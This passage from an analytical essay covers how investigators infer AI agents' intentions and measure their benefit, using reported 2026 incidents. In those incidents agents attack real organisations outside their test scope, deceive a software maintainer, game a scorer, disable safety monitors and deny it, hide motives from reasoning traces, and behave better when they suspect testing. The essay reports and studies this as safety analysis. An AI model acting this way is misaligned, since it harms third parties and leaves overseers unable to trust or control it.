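Comparing single runs would often lead someone to find an intention that wasn't there. Comparing twenty runs of each kind would be much better. If the agent asked for payslips in 18 of 20 ordinary runs but in only 8 of 20 runs where the ticket closes automatically, the gap would be about 3.3 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. The GPT-4 examples are single exchanges, so they illustrate the method but don't establish much about GPT-4.

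### How far could the agent have steered away?

A doctoral thesis by Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, measures something different. It compares the chance that an agent reaches a result with the highest and lowest chances that any reasonable policy could have achieved. The gap between those extremes is the agent's *agency*, and the agent's position within the gap is its *intention quotient*:

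$$\text{agency} = P_{\max} - P_{\min} \qquad\qquad \text{intention quotient} = \frac{P_{\text{agent}} - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

If the housing agent files complete claims 60% of the time and blank forms otherwise, tenants get paid with probability 0.48. The agent could make that probability anything from 0 to 0.8, so its agency is 0.8 and its quotient for payment is 0.6. In a city where clerks pay 95% of complete claims and 90% of incomplete ones, its agency would be only 0.05. The agent could hardly affect the result there, so we could infer little about its aim from the payments.

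Cano Córdoba tested the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian. The car's quotient for a collision was high, at 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18. The road was slippery and a parked truck hid the pedestrian, so even a well-meaning driver might not have avoided the crash. To get better evidence, the program varied how slippery the road was and how readily the pedestrian stepped out, and sometimes removed the truck. If average agency was at least 0.5, a quotient above 0.75 counted as evidence of intention and one below 0.25 as evidence against it.

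| How the driver behaves | Scenarios examined | Intention quotient | Agency | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The reckless driver's middling score makes sense because it neither sought a collision nor avoided one. But Cano Córdoba wrote all three drivers to behave in these ways, so the experiment shows only that the method can recover a known answer. The experiment also relied on a complete model of the street, with about 120,000 possible states. Nobody has a comparable model of everything a language-model agent might do with a browser and an email account.

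The quotient also can't separate an aim from a side effect. If the housing agent always files complete claims, its quotient is 1 for both closure and payment, because complete claims maximise both. Bob's quotient for destroying Alice's car would be high too. A high quotient shows that the agent steered towards a result, but we still need Ward and colleagues' test to find out whether that result was its reason for steering. A low quotient may be more useful. If an agent could easily have got tenants paid but rarely did, it either wasn't trying or was very bad at it.

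Neither method directly measures what an agent believed. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that misreads 30 km/h signs as 80 and speeds through quiet streets. Judged by the quotient, the car would appear to be speeding intentionally, although it was trying to obey the limit. Cano Córdoba therefore claims to find only evidence of intention, and argues that to other road users the car is "functionally equivalent" to one that speeds on purpose. That is true for someone crossing the road, but a mechanic fixing the car needs to know whether the fault is in its camera or its goal.

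### Scoring the agent or reading its design

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a *Functional Intentionality Test* that scores an agent from 0 to 4 on five things:

- **Purpose** is how well it keeps to a goal when something distracts it.
- **Foresight** is how far ahead it anticipates the effects of its actions.
- **Volition** is how readily it starts steps that nobody asked for.
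- **Temporal commitment** is whether it sticks to a plan over time and after interruptions.
- **Coherence** is whether its actions and explanations fit together.

The average of the five scores puts the agent at one of five levels. An average below 1 is level 0, and an average of 3.6 or more is level 4.

This test measures how much the system resembles an intentional actor, not what it was aiming at on a particular occasion. The agent that aims to close tickets and the agent that aims to get tenants paid could get identical scores. A high score would make the first agent more worrying, because it would pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

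Averaging can also hide important differences. An agent that scored 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else would average 3.2, as would an agent with four 3s and a 4. Both would be at level 3, even though the first pursues its goals relentlessly without anticipating any consequences. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest looking at the separate scores when choosing safeguards, which seems wiser than relying on the level.

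They describe the test as "a measurement proposal, not a validated benchmark". Nobody has yet shown that different scorers would agree, and an agent might behave differently while someone was scoring it. They want to match supervision to the kind of agent. For example, a lawyer might have to approve the key clauses in contracts drafted by a level 3 agent. They also suggest limiting an agent's memory to make it less persistent, though this could backfire in the housing office, where an agent might learn to ask for payslips if it remembered earlier refusals.

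Other evidence of purpose comes from how people built the agent. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, want courts to look for evidence of what the developer or deployer intended in the agent's *reward function* (the rule that scores a system during training), the objectives written into its code, and the examples used to adapt it to a task. Rewarding a system for getting round copyright protection would suggest that its developer specifically intended infringement. A goal such as maximising engagement "at all costs" might suggest recklessness or negligence if harm was foreseeable.

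They also treat a system's predictions as evidence of what its makers could have foreseen, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care the makers took.

This is a sensible way to investigate people, whom Mukherjee and Chang want to hold responsible, but it is a less reliable guide to the agent's own aim. Training was meant to teach the CoinRun agent to collect coins, but the agent learned to run to the end of the level, so anyone who inferred its aim from its reward would have been wrong.

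### Can investigators trust what an agent writes?

An agent may write down what it is trying to do in its reasoning trace, but traces often leave out the real reasons. Researchers have tested this by adding hints to questions, such as a note pointing to one of the answers. Models often follow the hint and then write an argument that never mentions it.

Training can make this worse. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad plans, it may learn to keep them out of the trace and carry them out anyway.

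Traces can still be valuable evidence, but mainly against the agent. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent aiming only at closure admits it in 30% of its traces, and that an agent aiming at payment writes something similar by mistake in 1%. An admission then multiplies the odds that the agent aimed only at closure by 30. A trace without an admission multiplies those odds by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.7, so it is only weak evidence that the agent aimed at payment.

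Behavioural tests can also mislead, because models sometimes act differently when they suspect a test. Some have written in their traces that a situation looks artificial and then behaved unusually well. A message saying that a ticket will close at five o'clock regardless might make an agent suspicious. The contractor could look for natural experiments instead. If its software already closes every open ticket on the last Friday of the month, the contractor may be able to tell from the logs whether the agent takes less care on those days.

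Researchers can also look inside a model for patterns of activity that accompany an idea, such as deceiving someone or being tested, and then strengthen or weaken a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Changing a pattern gives better evidence than detecting it, because a model can represent an idea without acting on it. These methods could eventually show when an agent is only pretending to be well-behaved. For now, a detector that works on simple, staged examples may fail on a real task, and outside investigators often can't access the model's internals.

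### If "intention" is the wrong word

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, warns against describing language models with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends", which invite people to imagine a human mind. A tenant who hears that the agent "intended" to get the rent paid might trust it as they would a conscientious caseworker. Ward and colleagues cite this warning and reply that a definition people can test against an agent's behaviour lets them use "intends" precisely.

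But under their behavioural definition, even a thermostat would seem to intend a warm room, because it stops heating when the sun warms the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition could apply to a very broad range of systems, and say that it suits a system better the more the system behaves like a rational agent. They think GPT-4 comes close enough for the definition to be useful, but admit that it's unclear how far language models fit the assumptions behind it.

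A more practical objection is that one model can show different aims under different prompts. GPT-4 tried to make people say "banana" only because its instructions told it to. Asking what the *model* intends may therefore be misleading, and it is more useful to ask what it does with this contractor's instructions, tools and records. The contractor should run the tests again if it rewrites the prompt.

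Functional intention survives these objections because it implies nothing about experience or blame. It is useful only if it predicts behaviour. Saying that the agent "intends to close the ticket" predicts what it will do in situations nobody has tried. For example, it should be tempted to mark a difficult claim as a duplicate if the software lets it. A sceptic's alternative, that the agent "stops chasing payslips when the ticket will close anyway", describes the trials already run equally well but doesn't make that prediction.

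The contractor can check that prediction. If the agent starts marking difficult claims as duplicates, the contractor has good reason to keep describing it as aiming at closure, whatever is or isn't going on inside it. If the agent doesn't use the button and keeps writing to tenants about their payslips, the description was probably wrong.

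## What investigators learned about motive in the agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real people or organisations during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, an agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. The investigators had far better records than a housing contractor is likely to keep, but they still found it hard to tell what the agents had been trying to do.

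### Why 700 agents attacked Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking exercises. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to exchange messages. About 700 of those then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In August, after OpenAI let them study the records, three outside researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the *scorer*, the program that determined whether they had passed the test (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had described agents breaking in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that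 tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

The agents' behavior supports this conclusion. Days before the attack, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise, but they held back because they thought the scorer would also check how they had got it. By Ward and colleagues' test, getting the answers can't have been a sufficient reason for the attack, because the agents already had them. A worked solution might still have helped an agent satisfy the scorer, but many agents were confident that their exercise had no proper solution. They were often right, since the people who made the exercises estimate that 30–40% are impossible to solve as intended.

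The agents' written reasoning is less decisive evidence of motive. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Asked to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The two motives would tie if 15 of those 60 agents belonged in the other group. The researchers say that the motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the labels carefully.

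Neither motive explains why some agents took risks for the others. Several agents near the end of their runs tried experiments that could have ruined their own chances, so that they could send the others information they would never be able to use themselves. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do that. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might explain the behavior, but the outside team did not investigate the training.

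### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

At least one agent decided to stay out because it judged the activity malicious, and another stopped a colleague from emailing a real researcher. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that used the message board during the attack's main phase soon joined in. The researchers found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one.

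This makes the finding about motive less reassuring than it might sound. The agents' aim, to understand a scorer, was fairly petty and wasn't hatred of Hugging Face. But they knew the company hadn't agreed to what they were doing and carried on, which Strawson would count as indifference in a human.

The scoring may have encouraged them. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined it. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays a report in Fortune, they found that an agent that couldn't solve its exercise got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. If a pass is worth 1 and a fail 0, an agent with a chance *p* of cheating undetected therefore expects *p* from cheating and nothing from honesty. With a penalty *c* for getting caught, cheating is worth

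$$p - (1-p)c$$

At *p* = 20%, any penalty larger than a quarter of a pass would make honesty the better choice. Knox thinks the missing penalty was probably one cause of the behaviour, but not the only one.

### What the finding about motive rests on

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was too much to read in the time they had, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse it.

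About 5% of the attacking agents ran on that same model. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may be too charitable. They also couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They took a while to catch some of its errors and expect that others remain.

The agents had altered some of the records, though the researchers found only small changes. About 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model. The researchers had no access to it, so they couldn't rerun it with one fact changed, as Ward and colleagues' method requires.

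OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The researchers state that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their judgement calls.

I think the evidence is good enough to reject the simple story about stolen answers, because it includes what the agents did. The evidence for the 60–30 split is much weaker. The evidence that agents knew they were out of bounds falls between the two. It consists of direct quotations from several runs, but the researchers searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for it, so we can't tell how many of the 700 had the same thought.

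From a record of outcomes alone, Hugging Face would have seen a serious break-in, while OpenAI would have seen nothing unusual in its test results. This is because the scorer never made the check the agents were guarding against, and ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that, by OpenAI's account, the agents' scores didn't improve. A record of intentions alone would have shown that the agents were trying to pass a test, but not how far they had got into another company's systems.

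### Did Anthropic's models think the targets were real?

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic first described the breaches as closer to operational failures, and said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation.

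In September it withdrew that claim. It said it should not have been so confident about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". A longer investigation gave a different answer for each model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched that of the fictional target.
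- An unreleased research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It stopped its attack when it realised its mistake.
- Claude Mythos 5 went on calling its surroundings a simulation despite considerable evidence that they were real. It published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security firm's database.

Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, so its outcomes look at least as bad as those of Mythos 5. Anthropic believes all 15 systems in the Mythos case belonged to security firms that deliberately install suspicious software to study it. Yet Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5 because of how it had treated the evidence.

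Investigators took the results that Mythos 5 had received and showed them to fresh copies of the model, one at a time and without the surrounding story. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

The investigators then replayed the incident, adding clues that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to the attack. The share of replays in which it said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If Mythos 5 had gone ahead because of a mistaken belief, weakening that belief should have made it hold back more often.

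The belief still made some difference. When a message said unambiguously that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It seems to have needed far more proof to stop than to continue. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

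Opus 4.7 responded better to clues that nobody had authorised the attack. They made it much less likely to proceed, so its problem was mostly that it never checked for authorisation. The research model's good behaviour was partly luck. When Anthropic reran it from nearby points, it continued the attack in most runs.

Investigators who judged intentions only by reasoning traces, which may not show what drove a model, would have cleared Mythos 5, the model that worried Anthropic most. Anthropic tested this by running new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning on the incidents. The software caught the other two models, but it cleared Mythos 5 after concluding from that model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk.

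Anthropic got these results by studying its own products, and it used AI models to grade many of the answers. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which will also cover a fourth incident that Anthropic found in August.

### The maintainer who refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found a case in which the attack failed. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

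In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used deception to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions had caused real-world harm.

A record of this case that listed only outcomes would be almost empty. The reason to act is what the agent might do next time, as with the caretaker who blocked the vent while his tenant was on holiday. The agent had gone well beyond preparation, and AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the attempt from succeeding.

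AISI had given some agents faulty instructions that made the exercise look impossible to solve without going out of bounds. That resembles the Hugging Face case, but faulty instructions can't fully explain the behavior, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly. Nobody had told the agents to deceive people or specifically told them not to.

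In August, AISI said it had a "mixed picture" of what the agent believed about the people it targeted. AISI and Anthropic each published a further study on 23 October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating people as simulated. The Indian Express reported in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that it never mistook simulated people for real ones. An agent that was merely confused should make both kinds of mistake.

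The researchers also gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, edited to make clear that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks didn't fall. Anthropic had found that an unambiguous message did stop the model, and the position of the message may explain the difference. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder about which systems were in bounds stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of replays when it came last, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier. AISI put its correction in a summary, so the model may have treated it as old information.

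In Järviniemi and colleagues' most troubling result, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked, it would say that attacking would harm real people. But the researchers put that question to separate copies, so the copy that attacked may never have considered it. If a human had attacked, whether they had considered the harm could determine whether they were reckless or negligent under the Model Penal Code. The experiment shows that the model could have recognised the danger, which is a good reason to correct the model, but not that recognising the danger would have stopped it.

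The behaviour recurred across runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs as out of bounds. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the worst run from a particular point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

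It is still unclear why the other models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models have improved through better training or because they notice they are being tested. If they do better because they notice the tests, their good results may not carry over to real work. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it thinks everything is simulated.

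### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI delayed the release of its next large model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before anyone was hurt. It announced the delay on 28 September, citing safety concerns raised by its own researchers. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the company said that the model was much better at completing tasks but that it had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

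The model had no record with the public, and a record of completed tasks would have favoured releasing it. OpenAI judged it by its conduct in tests. The company didn't need to know why the model exceeded its permissions to decide that customers shouldn't have it yet. An agent that exceeds its permissions out of eagerness can delete the same files as one that is hiding something.

OpenAI will need to know more about why the model exceeded its permissions before it can fix the model. Clearer instructions might be enough if the model misunderstands its permissions, but they probably won't help much if it understands them and goes ahead anyway, as many of the Hugging Face attackers did.

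### Who needed to know the motive?

The people involved in these cases needed different facts:

| Case | People affected | Developer or tester | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Which systems and data the agents reached | Why agents that knew the limits ignored them | When OpenAI noticed, and what its safeguards missed |
| Anthropic's three breaches | What the models copied or deleted | Whether proof that a target is real stops the model | Whether anyone had checked that the tests were isolated |
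| AISI's test | Who was behind the code and the messages | Whether the agent would do it again | That the attempt took place, although it failed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Which limits it tends to exceed (for future customers) | Whether it misunderstands its limits or ignores them | What the tests found, and what result would permit release |

The second column is almost entirely about outcomes and conduct. Knowing that the agents were looking for the scorer might have helped Hugging Face guess which files they had opened, but the company would still have had to check. It also needed to know quickly who was attacking it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI discovered its own models were responsible at least a week after the first problematic behaviour, and that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then.

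Regulators sometimes need to know an agent's motive. Nobody has reported any injuries from the Hugging Face attack, so under SB 53 much would depend on whether the agents used deception to get around OpenAI's controls. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people. A regulator deciding whether to fine OpenAI would be more interested in what the company's staff knew before July.

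For developers, motive can change the remedy. While Anthropic thought its models had simply mistaken real targets for simulated ones, isolating the tests properly looked like most of the solution. After it found biased reasoning, it also added pre-release tests and looked for the cause in its training, though it didn't find a single one. AISI tightened internet access and monitoring without waiting to learn what the agent had believed. In its October post, AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. It also studied motive because people increasingly give these models long tasks without supervision.

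Sometimes a developer has to act before it knows an agent's motive. On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs earlier that month. One had been told not to send messages on the office chat system, and turned off alerts meant for the security team. The other removed its own monitor and then denied doing so. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

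OpenAI can restore the monitors without knowing which explanation is right. To test the first case, it could rerun the job many times without the instruction about messages. If the agent then left the alerts on, excessive obedience would be a good explanation; otherwise, OpenAI would have to look for another reason.

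## How to measure whether an agent benefited the people it served

A housing office that is about to renew an agent's contract has to work out whether the agent helped anyone, and most of the evidence it can easily get doesn't show that. The investigators of the 2026 incidents, who wanted to know what the agents had done and why, didn't have to answer this question.

Suppose 2,000 tenants apply for help with their rent, and all of them qualify. The office picks 1,000 at random and sends them to the contractor's agent. The other 1,000 get the ordinary help, which is an appointment with a caseworker. With made-up numbers, the office could measure the agent's work in five ways:

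| Measure | Agent's 1,000 tenants |
|---|---|
| The agent reports the claim as complete | 900 |
| The claim contains every required document | 810 |
| The tenant is happy with the service | 850 |
| The tenant has the money three months later | 620 |
| The tenant has the money because of the agent | about 40 |

The last figure depends on the caseworkers' group, where 580 tenants got the money. A contractor advertising 90% and a critic complaining of 4% could be describing the same agent.

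### Where the chain breaks

The agent's own report is the easiest measure to get, but it depends on what the agent counts as complete. At least 90 of the 900 claims lacked a document. In some of Cao and colleagues' corrupt successes, the agent also claimed to have done something it hadn't.

Someone can check the claims, but a complete claim is only an output. At least 190 complete claims brought in no money, perhaps because the office lost them or refused them for something that wasn't on the checklist.

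The tenants' approval doesn't fill that gap. If the office surveys tenants on the day of filing, they can judge only whether the agent was quick and polite. At least 230 of the 850 tenants who approved never got the money.

An output can also fail to help because a person has to act on it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave three language models ten medical scenarios that doctors had written. On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance, 56.3% of the time.

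The researchers then gave the same scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK. They randomly assigned some to use one of the models and told the rest to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People without one had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, and did about as well at choosing what to do.

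In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, well below their rate when working alone, partly because people left things out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only partial information. Even when the model mentioned the right condition, people often didn't pick it. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and people were hardly any better than chance at choosing between them. When two people described the same kind of brain bleed in very similar words, one reply correctly recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

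Cheaper tests without human users would not have shown this. On some topics, a model scored above 80% on exam questions while people using it scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the human users with simulated ones, the simulated users scored higher than the humans, and the two sets of scores were only weakly related.

The participants were role-playing, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully. Much stronger models have also replaced the ones tested, which date from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). Newer models may ask better questions, but a developer can't establish that from exam scores, since the older models had excellent scores too.

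An agent that files the claim itself has an advantage over a chatbot here, because the tenant doesn't have to act on advice. But the agent still depends on the tenant to send the right payslips.

### Forty tenants or none

The random split lets the office compare the agent with something. The agent's tenants did better by 62 − 58 = 4 percentage points, but a different random draw would have put different tenants in each group, so some of that gap could be chance. The standard error of the difference is

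$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{1000}+\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −0.3 to 8.3 points. For every thousand tenants, the agent may have won payment for anywhere from 3 fewer to 83 more than the caseworkers would have.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the agent made no difference. If the true gain is 4 points, a trial of this size has only about a 45% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero. Researchers usually want at least 80%, which requires this many tenants in each group:

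$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.62\times0.38 + 0.58\times0.42)}{0.04^2} \approx 2{,}350$$

Smaller gains quickly become expensive to detect. For a gain of 2 points, the office would need about 9,500 tenants in each group.

The office may not need that much certainty. If the agent costs $30 less per claim than a caseworker, the office could reasonably keep it on the present evidence, because the interval makes it unlikely that the agent leaves tenants much worse off on average. If the agent costs $50 more per claim, a gain of 4 points means the office spends $1,250 for each extra payment. That is too much if each payment is worth $900, unless the payments also prevent evictions.

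The office should keep every tenant in the group it first assigned them to, even if some give up on the agent and call a caseworker. Otherwise the agent's results could look better because its hardest cases had left the group. The office should also choose in advance which outcome to measure and when. A contractor that can choose between payments after one, two and three months will report the best of them.

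### Better notes and similar patients

Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh when she listened to an infant's chest. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart problem. Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed it on any other day, and credited an AI tool that checks her work.

Her story is a claim about what would have happened without the tool. It may well be true, but nobody can check it. Reporters are also less likely to hear about visits in which the tool distracted someone.

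AI Consult is a tool that runs inside the medical records system of Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. It uses GPT-4o to review a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits after Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of the visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. That was about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

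About a week later, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily explain that gap, and about 60% of the patients had no outcome data.

The evidence on errors also has weaknesses. The physicians who rated the visits saw only the notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

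*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a newer trial that examined patient outcomes more closely. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. It randomised the 103 clinicians rather than the patients, because a clinician who learns something from the tool can't forget it when treating the next patient. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

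The failure rate was 2.2% for patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic, for example, accounted for 23% of the patients in the tool's group but only 9% of the others. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but a result that depends so much on the adjustment isn't strong evidence of benefit.

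The notes improved again, and so did the treatment plans. There are several reasons why patients might not have clearly benefited:

- Nearly everyone recovered anyway, so the tool had few failures to prevent.
- Clinicians often ignored good advice. Experts rated about 92% of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed fewer than 20%.
- Fourteen days may be too short. A child whose heart defect goes unnoticed might seem fine for months.
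- The trial was too small for rare events. Simulations suggested that it would take more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in outcomes such as hospital admissions and deaths.

The best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. So the tool probably didn't have a large effect on short-term recovery, but Njeri could still be right about the infant, because a few cases like his would hardly change the average.

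The housing office can measure benefit more easily than Penda can. Its own payment records show who got the money, so it doesn't depend on people answering the phone. Also, 42% of the caseworkers' tenants went unpaid, so a good agent has plenty of room to do better than they did.

### Can the users just tell us?

Software developers seem well placed to judge whether a tool helps them, since they use it all day and know their own work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this with 16 developers and 246 tasks on projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether the developers could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

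The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI. Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut the time by 20%.

This was a small trial with tools from early 2025, and its result on speed is now out of date. The gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed is still a concern. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

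Penda's users were similarly positive. Every clinician with the tool who answered Korom and colleagues' survey said it had improved the quality of their care, although more than a third of those with the tool didn't answer. The clinicians may have been right about their own work, but they couldn't see what happened to their patients afterwards.

Patients can be even worse judges. In the same study, 12.3% of patients who got only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere afterwards, compared with 7.9% of those who got inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicines they felt they needed. The analysis wasn't planned in advance and the two groups may have differed in other ways, but a clinic that measured its quality by how few patients went elsewhere could mistake inappropriate prescribing for better care.

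#### Thumbs up for bad advice

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar problem in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They used other Claude models to find conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In one pattern, Claude agreed with a user that ordinary events proved a conspiracy against them. In another, it wrote the full text of a user's messages to a partner.

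Severe cases were rare. The most common type of severe case, a serious risk of distorting someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 cases daily.

In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, the conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted ("it wasn't me", in one summary). Most users who had acted on a false belief still held it, so they had no reason to change their rating.

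The finding has limits. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and the researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, usually couldn't see what users did next. They acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a real wish to let someone else decide, not just a short-sighted preference. A user who knowingly hands over a decision and remains glad of it is much less clearly harmed than one who believes in an imaginary conspiracy.

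#### Thirty years later

Asking people later whether they benefited doesn't always show whether they did. In 1939, the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study began sending counsellors to boys in Massachusetts who seemed at risk of becoming delinquent. The organisers matched the boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair got the help. According to Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, counsellors visited the boys at home, tutored them and took them on trips for an average of five and a half years.

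In the 1970s, the criminologist Joan McCord traced the men and asked whether the programme had helped them. *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (McCord, 1978) reports that their answers suggested it had. But when she compared them with the men whom the coin toss had left out of the programme, those who had received help had done no better on any outcome and worse on several. They were more likely to have died before 35, to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, and, if they had committed one crime, to have committed another.

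If you compare enough outcomes, a few will differ by chance, so any single difference on the list could be due to chance. It is harder to explain why none of the outcomes favoured the men who had received help. Even if every difference were due to chance, the men's praise would not be evidence of a lasting benefit.

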